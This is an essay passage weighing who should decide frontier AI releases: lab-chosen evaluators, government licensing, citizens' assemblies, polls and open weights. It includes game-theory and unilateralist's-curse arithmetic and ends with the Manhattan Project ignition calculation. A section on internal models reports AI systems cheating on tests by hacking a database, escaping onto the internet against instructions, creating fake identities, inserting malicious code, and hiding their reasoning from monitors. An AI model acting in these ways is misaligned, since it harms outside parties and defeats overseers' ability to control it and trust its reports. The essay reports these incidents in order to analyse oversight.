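Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and CNA reports that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR has since obtained better terms, but others have not. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, has a lower tier of access and needs the company's approval to publish.

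In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. He argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and that its people are too close to the people they assess. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One co-author of its November research received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, according to Mother Jones. METR has since changed its rules so that someone in that position would have to withdraw. It also takes no money from AI labs.

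Gyges is right that an evaluator that works by invitation can't stop a company, though it can embarrass one. The objection is weaker against a licensing system, in which the regulator would choose the evaluator and the developer could not dismiss it. The social ties would be harder to remove, because few people understand frontier models and many of them know one another. Cotra proposes publishing as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Redactions like those in November limit how well that works.

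### Governments that want the models for themselves

A government that licenses AI models may also want to use them. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) notes that the White House, despite its stated commitment to deregulation, took a regulatory approach to Anthropic, which had refused under pressure to remove protections from its technology. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. If the same administration could refuse a license, it could withhold approval until the company gave way in such a dispute. The Common Dreams article says that licensing must not be used to extract favors, including unrestricted military access.

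*Are frontier models really too dangerous?* warns that as more people rely on AI for information, a government with authoritarian leanings could use a pause before release to influence how models describe the world. It argues that companies could disprove such influence only by opening up their models and the entire training process. If a model is dangerous, publishing its weights may do more harm than the influence itself.

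The law could reduce the temptation by listing the dangers that justify a refusal, keeping the regulator separate from the military and intelligence agencies, and requiring written reasons that a court can review. As far as the reports show, none of these protections applied to GPT-5.6, because the government had only made a request. Court review is also slow. The June shutdown lasted less than three weeks, and many courts would have taken longer than that to rule on a challenge. A longer shutdown could seriously damage a company before it won its case.

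### Rules that stop at borders

An American licensing requirement could keep a foreign company's product off the American market, but it couldn't prevent a developer abroad from publishing open weights that Americans then download. The requirement might also give less careful developers abroad time to catch up.

The Common Dreams article answers that countries have solved similar problems through agreements with inspection, as with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. Inspectors would have something to look for with AI, because the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories and frontier training needs huge data centers. But an agreement needs willing governments, and after meeting Xi Jinping in September, Trump rejected cooperation on AI and agreed only to a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

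Even without a treaty, a national regulator could usefully delay a model's release for a few months. ChinaTalk estimates that America leads China by six or seven months, which suggests that defenders would have time to repair the flaws the model can find before a Chinese lab had an equivalent. Blocking a release for years would work only if China also agreed to it.

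## The case for letting citizens decide

A licensing regulator would take the release decision away from people who profit from it and give it to officials. But most of the people a bad release could harm live outside the country that appointed those officials. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that organizes public input into AI, objects in *Alignment Assemblies* that a small share of the people affected decide by default when to release models and how much risk to run.

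People who want citizens to decide instead rely on three claims, often without separating them:

1. People exposed to a serious risk must consent to it.
2. How much risk is acceptable is a question of values, which expertise cannot settle.
3. The public will accept a decision as legitimate if citizens made it.

### Consent, values and legitimacy

The most demanding argument for letting citizens decide is that people should consent to the risks they bear. A patient can refuse an operation, but nobody can opt out of the risk that criminals will use a new AI model. If everyone exposed had to agree, one person could block any release, or any power plant. Supporters therefore settle for a majority vote, or for a small group that represents everyone. Neither amounts to consent in the patient's sense, because people who lose the vote still bear the risk. Both fit a weaker claim, that people at risk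 should have a fair share in the decision. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that a democratic process would have to start with whether to build the technology at all, and a vote on a finished model comes too late for that.

The claim about values is easier to defend. In the earlier example, holding back a medical model for six months would lead to 5,000 deaths. If experts agreed that the delay would remove a 1 percent chance of a million deaths, delaying would be the right choice under the formula. Someone who gives more weight to near-certain deaths than to unlikely ones would still release the model, and no further test could prove her wrong. But experts seldom agree on such probabilities. METR and its critics argued mostly about how large the risk was and who could measure it, and citizens have no special authority on those questions. The claim therefore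 supports letting citizens set the acceptable level of risk while experts judge whether a model meets it. Americans seem to want both kinds of input. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), they thought 57 percent of the focus in policy debates should be on science and 42 percent on the public's values.

The third claim is a prediction with little evidence so far. Brussels regularly brings together 45 citizens and 15 members of its regional parliament to propose policies. According to Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026), many promoters of such assemblies believe that people who take part, or know someone who does, feel heard and become less likely to vote for extremists. But the proposals are often not binding, so these assemblies rarely show whether the public would accept a refusal it disliked. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey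 in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI. That supports independent evaluators at least as much as citizens chosen by lot.

### The stag hunt

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, base their argument on rivalry. Their essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) appeared in the magazine Noema eleven days after Amodei's call for a slowdown. It describes a race between companies within a larger race between Washington and Beijing. In their view, the larger race gives companies their best excuse to keep racing, because American labs and officials argue that China will win if the labs slow down.

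Landemore and Tang compare both races to a "stag hunt", after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, and deny that either is a simple prisoner's dilemma. A party of hunters can bring down a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, so one leaves only after losing faith that the others will stay. For AI, the stag is a pace slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. The table ranks the outcomes for A, which can be a company or a country, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

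| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4: both gain time to make AI safe | 1: A falls behind, and the danger arrives anyway |
| **A races** | 3: A leads for a while, but the danger arrives | 2: neither leads, and the danger arrives |

This game is the earlier prisoner's dilemma with 3 and 4 swapped. A now does better by slowing down if B slows down, and by racing if B races, so A's choice depends on how far it trusts B. If we treat the ranks as payoffs and *q* is the chance that B slows down, slowing down is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) to A on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). A should therefore slow down when *q* is above 50 percent. If A cares more about safety and values a shared slowdown at 10 instead of 4, it needs less trust in B and should slow down once *q* passes 12.5 percent.

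In a stag hunt, the players will slow down without being forced if they are assured that the others are slowing down too. That assurance is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player races whatever the other does. Whether it would help here therefore depends on how the American and Chinese governments rank the outcomes. Trump put winning first when he said that "whoever wins AI wins". Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that the White House adviser David Sacks told the labs they could slow down on their own if they thought it necessary. China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". Governments do bluff in public, but these statements look more like a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt, at least on the American side.

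Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Evaluators with employee-level access could do the verification. But the labs engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival company has little reason to trust the verdict, and a rival government has even less. A Chinese official reading METR's November review would find the most important evidence redacted. Landemore and Tang want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments.

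This is a good argument for a neutral witness, but it doesn't show that the witness should be made up of ordinary citizens. Inspectors appointed jointly by Washington and Beijing might reassure both governments just as well. Whether a lab has secretly started a larger training run is a question of fact, which an assembly would need evaluators to answer. An assembly could improve on the present arrangement by hiring the evaluators and setting the thresholds itself, but the reason for giving citizens that job would have to come from the claim about values.

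### How an assembly would be chosen, informed and given force

In an interview published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang favored choosing assembly members by lot and said that random groups of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 people tend to agree on the same thing, so a small one saves time. Much smaller groups are less reliable. If 60 percent of a population favors a release, a random group of 40 will lack a majority for it about 13 percent of the time, while a group of 1,000 almost never will. Organizers can reduce the error by balancing the group for age, education and similar traits. Tang added that even an assembly of 10,000 would leave out almost everyone on Earth, and wanted local meetings to inform it, along with some direct democracy.

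Landemore described a fuller process a month before the joint essay, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It would produce a kind of world constitution for AI in three stages:

1. Within months, the companies' chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft.
2. People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
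3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would send their results to a global assembly. It could ratify, amend or replace the draft, and the United Nations would convene it.

Members of the final assembly would therefore start from the arguments of many earlier groups. No court could enforce their text, but countries or companies that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to favorable chip supplies. Landemore compares the text to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite and has gained influence over decades. She admits that many countries that signed the declaration violate it daily.

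A declaration that takes decades to gain influence would be too slow to address the severe damage Amodei feared within 6 to 12 months. The first stage also depends on the companies whose conduct is in question. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with a survey of values in 88 countries and found that the models' answers were often more extreme than the average person's. A summary written by such models could distort what people had told them.

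Other designs would give citizens more direct power. Democracy Without Borders reports that Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed that an assembly drawn from around the world replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. Such a board could refuse a release, but OpenAI would first have to accept the new arrangement. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans serving two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would select three constitutions, documents that set out how a model should behave, from submissions by labs, researchers and the public. Developers that wanted federal contracts would have to train their models on one of the three. The government could impose this requirement through its buying power alone, but the council would have no say over when a model was released.

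### What companies and governments have tried

In the best-known experiment, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic trained a model on them, and in some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. That year, OpenAI's "Democratic Inputs to AI" program funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public views. Landemore, who advised the program, says it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. Meta held two forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed questions such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data.

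More recent exercises have been either very large and shallow or small and local. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries, within a week, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The sample left out people who avoid Claude, including many of those most worried about it. A small team at Anthropic then wrote Claude's constitution with advice from a few outside experts and from the model itself, and the company published it in January 2026.

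In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met and produced 20 proposals, alongside a survey of 734 people, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes another group of 40, randomly selected from Snohomish County in Washington State, who spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They studied possible savings, bias, accuracy and the environmental footprint of data centers, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. In Ireland, a national assembly on AI is one of 85 recommendations from a parliamentary committee, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*.

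None of these exercises asked whether a company should release a particular model, and there is no sign that any of them stopped or delayed a release. The 2023 constitution experiment did show that public input can change how a model behaves. Obsolete correctly objects that Anthropic alone decided what to do with the answers, but it is unfair to dismiss the experiment as dressed-up "market research" on that basis.

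### What people tell pollsters

Surveys reach far more people than assemblies do, and in 2026 they consistently found that most Americans wanted AI to move more slowly. The size of the majority depended on the question. Hendrix (2026) collected five national polls in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*.

| Poll (2026) | Sample | What it asked | Share for slower AI |
|---|---|---|---|
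| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Should US companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace of development or speed up? | 55% (12% stop) |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% (30% stop) |
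| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% |
| Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked about the same choice within two weeks, and their results differ by 22 points. The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac's question mentioned evaluating safety, which gave the delay a purpose and an end. Answers also differed by party. In the CBS poll, 68 percent of Democrats but only 41 percent of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down.

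Fewer surveys asked who should decide. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll of 1,690 people, found that 80 percent would let the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". When the government and a company disagree about safety, 49 percent would generally give the government the final say and 16 percent the company. The first question covers only systems already found to pose a risk, and whether a system poses one is usually the disputed part. Gallup asked about the tradeoff between rules and speed in 2025, and 80 percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9 percent preferred speed.

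In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The second condition would let the public refuse even if every expert were satisfied, which is close to the claim about consent. But the statement doesn't specify how to measure that support or which country's public has to give it. The choice of survey question could also decide the result. The institute's own survey, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, found that two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI likely to cause significant harm to humanity if built "without proper safeguards", but few people would expect much good from anything built that way.

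Citizens can also decide through elections. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash that gave Democrats at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes. Supporters of assemblies can fairly reply that an election mixes AI with every other issue. But an assembly's decision would get its legal force from the same Congress and president, so it could also be vetoed.

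### Knowledge and fear

Few people chosen by lot could tell whether a test for loss of control was well designed. Even experts can struggle to design one, and METR's specialists doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Supporters answer that members would study first, as a board of laypeople in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did before judging DNA research in 1976, and that members can set an acceptable level of risk without designing tests. This answer holds only if the members are briefed well. In Frazier's plan, experts in government and industry would write the training materials, so the companies would help teach the people who judge their models. Letting critics and developers question each other in front of the members, as in a trial, would reduce that influence.

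Members would also arrive with whatever fears the news had given them. Gardels (2026) suggests in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* that the developers' own warnings may add to those fears. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), the share of Americans who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. But ignorance of the technology doesn't explain the worry very well, since 48 percent of people who use AI every day said they were worried, compared with half of all Americans. Under Grady and Castro's cycle, these users should be much calmer.

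An assembly has one clear advantage over a poll: its members hear evidence and each other's arguments before they answer. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 such processes worldwide and cites growing evidence that they make opinion less polarized and produce well-reasoned recommendations. DemocracyNext promotes assemblies, and less polarized people can still all be wrong about a danger. Even so, an assembly's recommendations are a better basis for a decision than the answers of poll respondents who may have read only a headline.

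### Speed and secrecy

DemocracyNext also concedes that assemblies are slow, expensive and hard to scale. A group that needed several months to consider Claude Mythos Preview might have reported after other companies had built equally capable models. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* proposes holding one assembly before an emergency, to set limits within which officials could act quickly, and another afterward, to review whether they had acted legitimately. For example, an assembly in January 2026 could have decided that no company may widely release a model that turns flaws in major browsers into working attacks until the browser makers have had 90 days to fix the flaws. Officials could have applied that rule to Mythos Preview in an afternoon. Because such a rule would not cover an ability nobody had foreseen, the assembly would also have to say who may hold back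 a surprising model, and for how long.

Secrecy is a harder problem. In a television interview summarized in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang said that every check on AI must be thoroughly open. But publishing details of an unrepaired software flaw would help attackers, and so would a leak from a member of an assembly. This is manageable for hacking, because members need to know how many working attacks a model produced and how long repairs will take, and Anthropic published the first of these figures itself. For biological weapons, even a general account of what a model got right could help someone trying to make one. A government could vet the members who see such material, but then it would be choosing the citizens, and the group would no longer be random.

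### Whose citizens

A model sold worldwide exposes people everywhere to its risks, so a panel of Americans can't consent on everyone's behalf. A global assembly would have other problems. If organizers filled 1,000 seats in proportion to population, about 170 members would come from China, slightly more from India and only about 40 from the United States. An American president would be very unlikely to let that assembly stop an American company. The Chinese members might not be free to disagree with their government, which would give people who distrust Beijing less reason to trust the assembly's conclusions.

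Landemore would report results by region to keep real disagreements visible, such as the one between a Western emphasis on individual privacy and the greater weight that people in Africa and India often give to economic development and control over their own data. Regional answers would suit questions about how a chatbot should behave, because a company can adjust it for each country. They work less well for deciding whether to release a model that can break into computers. If one country's assembly approves such a model and its neighbor's refuses, attackers in the first country can still use it against hospitals in the second.

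## The case for wide access and the problem of models kept in-house

Developers, regulators and citizens' assemblies would all have the power to refuse a release. People who favor wide access object to the power itself, because whoever decides which models the public gets can also keep the best ones. Unlike Thierer's case for permissionless innovation, this argument doesn't rely on the record of exaggerated fears, because someone can believe that AI is very dangerous and still think it more dangerous if only a few people control it.

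### Against a general veto

The Stimson Center, a Washington foreign policy institute, worries mainly about concentration of power in its essay *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). It published the essay on June 29, seventeen days after the government order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The institute also criticized Anthropic's own restrictions. At launch, Anthropic notified Fable 5 users when safeguards passed their requests to a weaker model, except when a request looked like distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Researchers accused Anthropic of misleading people and hampering open research. The company apologized and made the switch visible two days after the launch.

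The shutdown also showed people abroad that Washington could cut off their access at will, and the Stimson Center expects some countries to choose Chinese models instead. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, complained in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that it was hard to build anything around a moving target. But he wanted clear regulation, so a licensing system with a published standard would satisfy him at least as well as no veto.

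Open models also have more ordinary benefits. People in poorer countries can adapt them cheaply to local needs and run them on their own machines without sending data to a foreign company. Scientists can repeat each other's work, and outsiders can look for faults without the developer's permission. The security company Aisle did something similar when it used smaller, widely available models to check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview.

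Wide access might help defenders too. A hospital outside Project Glasswing had to wait for someone else to find the flaws in its software. If everyone had the model, the hospital's own staff could look for them. But the flaws would still need to be fixed, and the Stimson Center notes that the people who repair software often can't keep up with existing reports. Thousands of new reports could lengthen the queue, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. The center therefore wants more spending on repairs and sturdier systems. The Trump administration had instead proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027.

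Restrictions may not last long in any case. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so by his estimate an open model with similar abilities would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. The Stimson Center concludes that restriction works only in the very short term. Even so, six months is enough time to repair many flaws. The institute accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, and that a small chance of harm per use adds up as more people use a model. It disagrees with Anthropic mostly about how long restrictions should last and what defenders do in the meantime.

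### The fight over open weights

The dispute is sharper over open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter Microsoft had organized in defense of open weights. OpenAI signed later. The signatories argued that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe, since attackers can break into those too. That is true, as the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview showed, but a developer can close a stolen account. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models, because it sells chips that people use to run them.

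Anthropic answered that it had never called for a ban and wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The blogger Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, replied that the company's position still amounts to a ban. The same test would certainly be harder for an open model to pass, because users can remove its filters and it would have to be safe without them. That isn't necessarily unfair, since the test is meant to show what a criminal could do with the release.

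A developer that filters its hosted service still has full access to the model itself. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) describes such a service as a small window into a model far more powerful than anything customers can reach. On this view, keeping the weights from the public to prevent misuse gives the people who have them much more power than everyone else. Open weights would reduce that imbalance, though by less than their defenders hope, because a company with a hundred times as many chips can run a hundred times as many copies.

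In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI whatever its builders prefer, just as early nation states disarmed warlords. Leicht accepts that the security risks are real, but fears that blind trust in the state would give intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees control of the technology. Leicht therefore calls for security measures that distribute some power as well as concentrating it.

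### The unilateralist's curse

Leaving every developer free to release powerful AI can lead to too many releases, even if no developer is greedy or careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when many people can each take an action on behalf of everyone, it will happen more often than it should.

Imagine that ten developers could each publish the weights of a similar model, and that doing so would in fact cause more harm than good. Each developer cares only about the common good, but has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that publication is worthwhile. A single mistake is enough, because the weights are then public. If *p* is each developer's chance of error and *n* is the number of developers, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

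1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of correctly judging that a model should not be published, the chance that all ten judge correctly is about 35 percent (0.9 to the tenth power), so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65 percent. The most optimistic developer decides for everyone, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

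This formula assumes that the developers' errors are independent. In practice, developers use similar tests and hire from one another, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The table compares independent errors with two other cases. In the middle column, the developers all rely on one shared judgment half the time and judge independently the other half. In the last column, they always share one judgment. Each developer is wrong 10 percent of the time in all three cases.

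| Developers | Independent errors | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make consulting other developers less useful. If ten developers each had a 10 percent error rate and their errors were independent, a majority would wrongly vote for publication only about once in 7,000 cases. If they always made the same mistakes, the vote would be wrong one time in ten. Commercial motives strengthen the curse. If the prospect of profit doubled each developer's error rate to 20 percent, the chance that at least one of ten independent developers wrongly published would rise to 89 percent.

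One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants ruined large areas of farmland. Similarly, Gokaslan and Cohen published their own version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, though no disaster followed. The unilateralist's curse is milder for a hosted model because the developer can withdraw it.

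The same arithmetic counts against giving many bodies a veto. Suppose a model would do more good than harm, but each of ten governments can block it everywhere and has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so by mistake. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 65 percent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. The curse is therefore a reason to make one decision for everyone, but it doesn't settle who should make it.

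A developer acting alone can correct for the curse by being more cautious. In one version of the model, each of four developers should publish only if its estimate of the net benefit exceeds the typical error in such estimates. Developers can also defer to a common rule. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that even letting the tallest person decide would remove most of the loss, although they prefer deferring to existing laws and institutions. People could still disagree with the group as long as they didn't act alone on that disagreement.

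*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. One of their cases is hard to judge. In the late 1970s, when only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, the staff of the magazine The Progressive worked out the mechanism and published it. They believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping other countries build the bomb. Defenders of open weights propose a similar tradeoff. It may turn out well, but the people exposed to the risk have no say in it.

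### Harm from models nobody released

Unreleased models also caused harm in 2026, although the curse might seem to favor keeping dangerous models in-house. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* explains that the attack on Hugging Face began with a test of hacking ability, in which OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model without their usual safeguards. The models cheated by breaking into a database at Hugging Face, which hosted the answers.

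A day before announcing the attack, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had found a way onto the internet and posted some test results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, despite an instruction to keep them private. OpenAI took the model out of internal use, improved its safeguards and then put it back. The public did not learn of the incident until at least ten weeks after it happened.

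Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions in tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, most of them by Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails.

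Testers had removed the safeguards in some of these cases, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often released products misbehave. But they show that outsiders can be harmed before a launch. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that it was like a new airplane crashing during a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers.

Internal models could also cause less visible harm. A dishonest employee or a thief could do more harm with an unfiltered internal model than with the public version. A model that helps to build its successor could hide an inconvenient result or introduce a fault into an experiment, and researchers might not notice because they don't know the right answer in advance. There is little outside oversight. California's law requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months, but the reports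 are private, the law sets no minimum standard for them, and a single state adviser reviews them. One legal expert thought that even the Hugging Face attack might not have counted as a reportable incident.

Mills explained in November why many employees doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn the rewards used in training. Researchers also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false version of it. Some insiders would therefore keep frontier models inside the companies and sell only products built with them, in fields such as science and mathematics. Mills's sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't check how common these behaviors are. But if the reports are right, keeping the models in-house wouldn't solve either problem, and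 fewer people would be able to notice them.

Anthropic already had such a model in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff used an unreleased model, Model 2, heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said it routinely trained exploratory models that it didn't intend to release.

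### Only released models for research

*If it's not safe for the public*, which Brinton published on the same day as Mills's report, proposes that AI companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research and development. Brinton argues that the lag between internal use and release hides progress from the public and intensifies the race between companies. Brinton calculates from a chart in METR's November review that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about 5 points on a capability index between late February and late September, or 5.4 points after allowing for the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable. Brinton accepts that the rule wouldn't slow development enough by itself, but thinks it would preserve the companies' revenue and the American lead over China.

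A week later, Patel (2026) made a similar proposal in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, as an amendment to Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Patel would require a model to be in public use for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor. The public version could still refuse dangerous requests, and even requests for help with advanced AI research.

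Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen otherwise. A public launch takes work on safeguards, legal questions and everyday skills such as making slides, none of which helps a company build its next model. As a company gets closer to superintelligence, getting there first matters more to it than selling its current model. Patel also argues that if a developer's monitoring can't catch a user making a weapon, the developer can't rely on it to catch a model sabotaging its successor.

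That argument is strong when the worry is that people can't control the model, but weaker when the worry is misuse. A criminal among millions of users can keep trying new ways around the safeguards, whereas a company can vet a few hundred researchers and watch what they do. A model could therefore be too dangerous for the public but reasonably safe for a small, supervised team. The rule would also give developers a reason to launch early, because the 90 days would start only at launch. And it could help Chinese labs, which learn from the American models they can access, unless the public versions blocked distillation.

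Outsiders would also have trouble enforcing the rule, since they can't see which model wrote a piece of code. Evaluators inside the company could check if they had access to its research records. Amodei's plan has a similar problem but doesn't require a release. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal deployment of one. While it delayed training its next model, it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This suggests that delaying internal use can be worthwhile and that those systems needed the work.

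### Misuse or concentrated power

Concentrated power, like the release of open weights, could be permanent, because a company or government far enough ahead might be able to stop anyone else from catching up. In the earlier formula, this danger belongs in *B*, the burden of delay. It is a weak objection to what Anthropic did in April 2026, because a few months of limited release probably adds little to *B* while rivals are close behind. It is a strong objection to keeping the best models in-house indefinitely, because years of internal use, with each hidden model helping to build a stronger one, could add a great deal.

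Much of the benefit of wide access doesn't require open weights, since customers can use a hosted model and outsiders can test it. Open weights add protection against abuse by the developer, or by a government that can give the developer orders. How much that protection is worth depends on how likely such abuse is and how much harm criminals would do with the weights.

The case for publishing weights sooner would be much stronger if an open model matched Mythos Preview at hacking, serious attacks barely increased after its release, and hospitals and small companies used it to repair their systems. If attacks instead rose faster than people could fix the flaws, longer limited releases would be justified. Neither result would settle the question for biology, because nobody can patch human bodies the way engineers patch software. Evidence that an unfiltered model lets untrained people make a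 dangerous pathogen would justify withholding its weights.

A widening gap between internal and public models would be evidence of concentrated power and would support Brinton and Patel, especially if companies used the hidden models to take over other industries or if officials gave access to political allies. A gap that stayed at a few months would make the danger less urgent. METR's chart is a start, but it covers only one company, and METR could draw it only because Anthropic gave it access.

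## How the choice of decider worked out for earlier technologies

It is too early to judge how well developers, officials, citizens or open publication handle powerful AI, but older technologies have a longer record. Weapons scientists alone decided whether to test the first atomic bomb. Researchers and then a city decided how to handle genetic engineering, Austrian voters decided whether to open a nuclear plant, and an American agency decides whether new drugs can be sold. These cases are not a random sample, so they can show how each way of deciding went right or wrong, but not how often.

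### Insiders in secret: the first atomic bomb

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues planning the American atomic bomb that it might ignite the atmosphere. The explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and if the energy released caused more nuclei to fuse, the reaction could spread around the Earth. Hans Bethe dismissed the idea immediately. Arthur Compton, a senior leader of the project, reportedly said that all work on the bomb should stop if there was even the slightest chance of igniting the atmosphere.

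A few physicists inside the secret Manhattan Project settled among themselves, by calculation, whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They had ruled it out by the time of the first test, on July 16, 1945, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a report dated August 1946.

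The reaction can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which take energy from the nuclei and give it off as radiation. The radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. Where the physics was uncertain, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed the worst case, for example that two nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell as low as 1.6, but only at temperatures that no planned bomb could produce in a large enough volume of air. Even at those temperatures, another process would remove more energy and stop the reaction.

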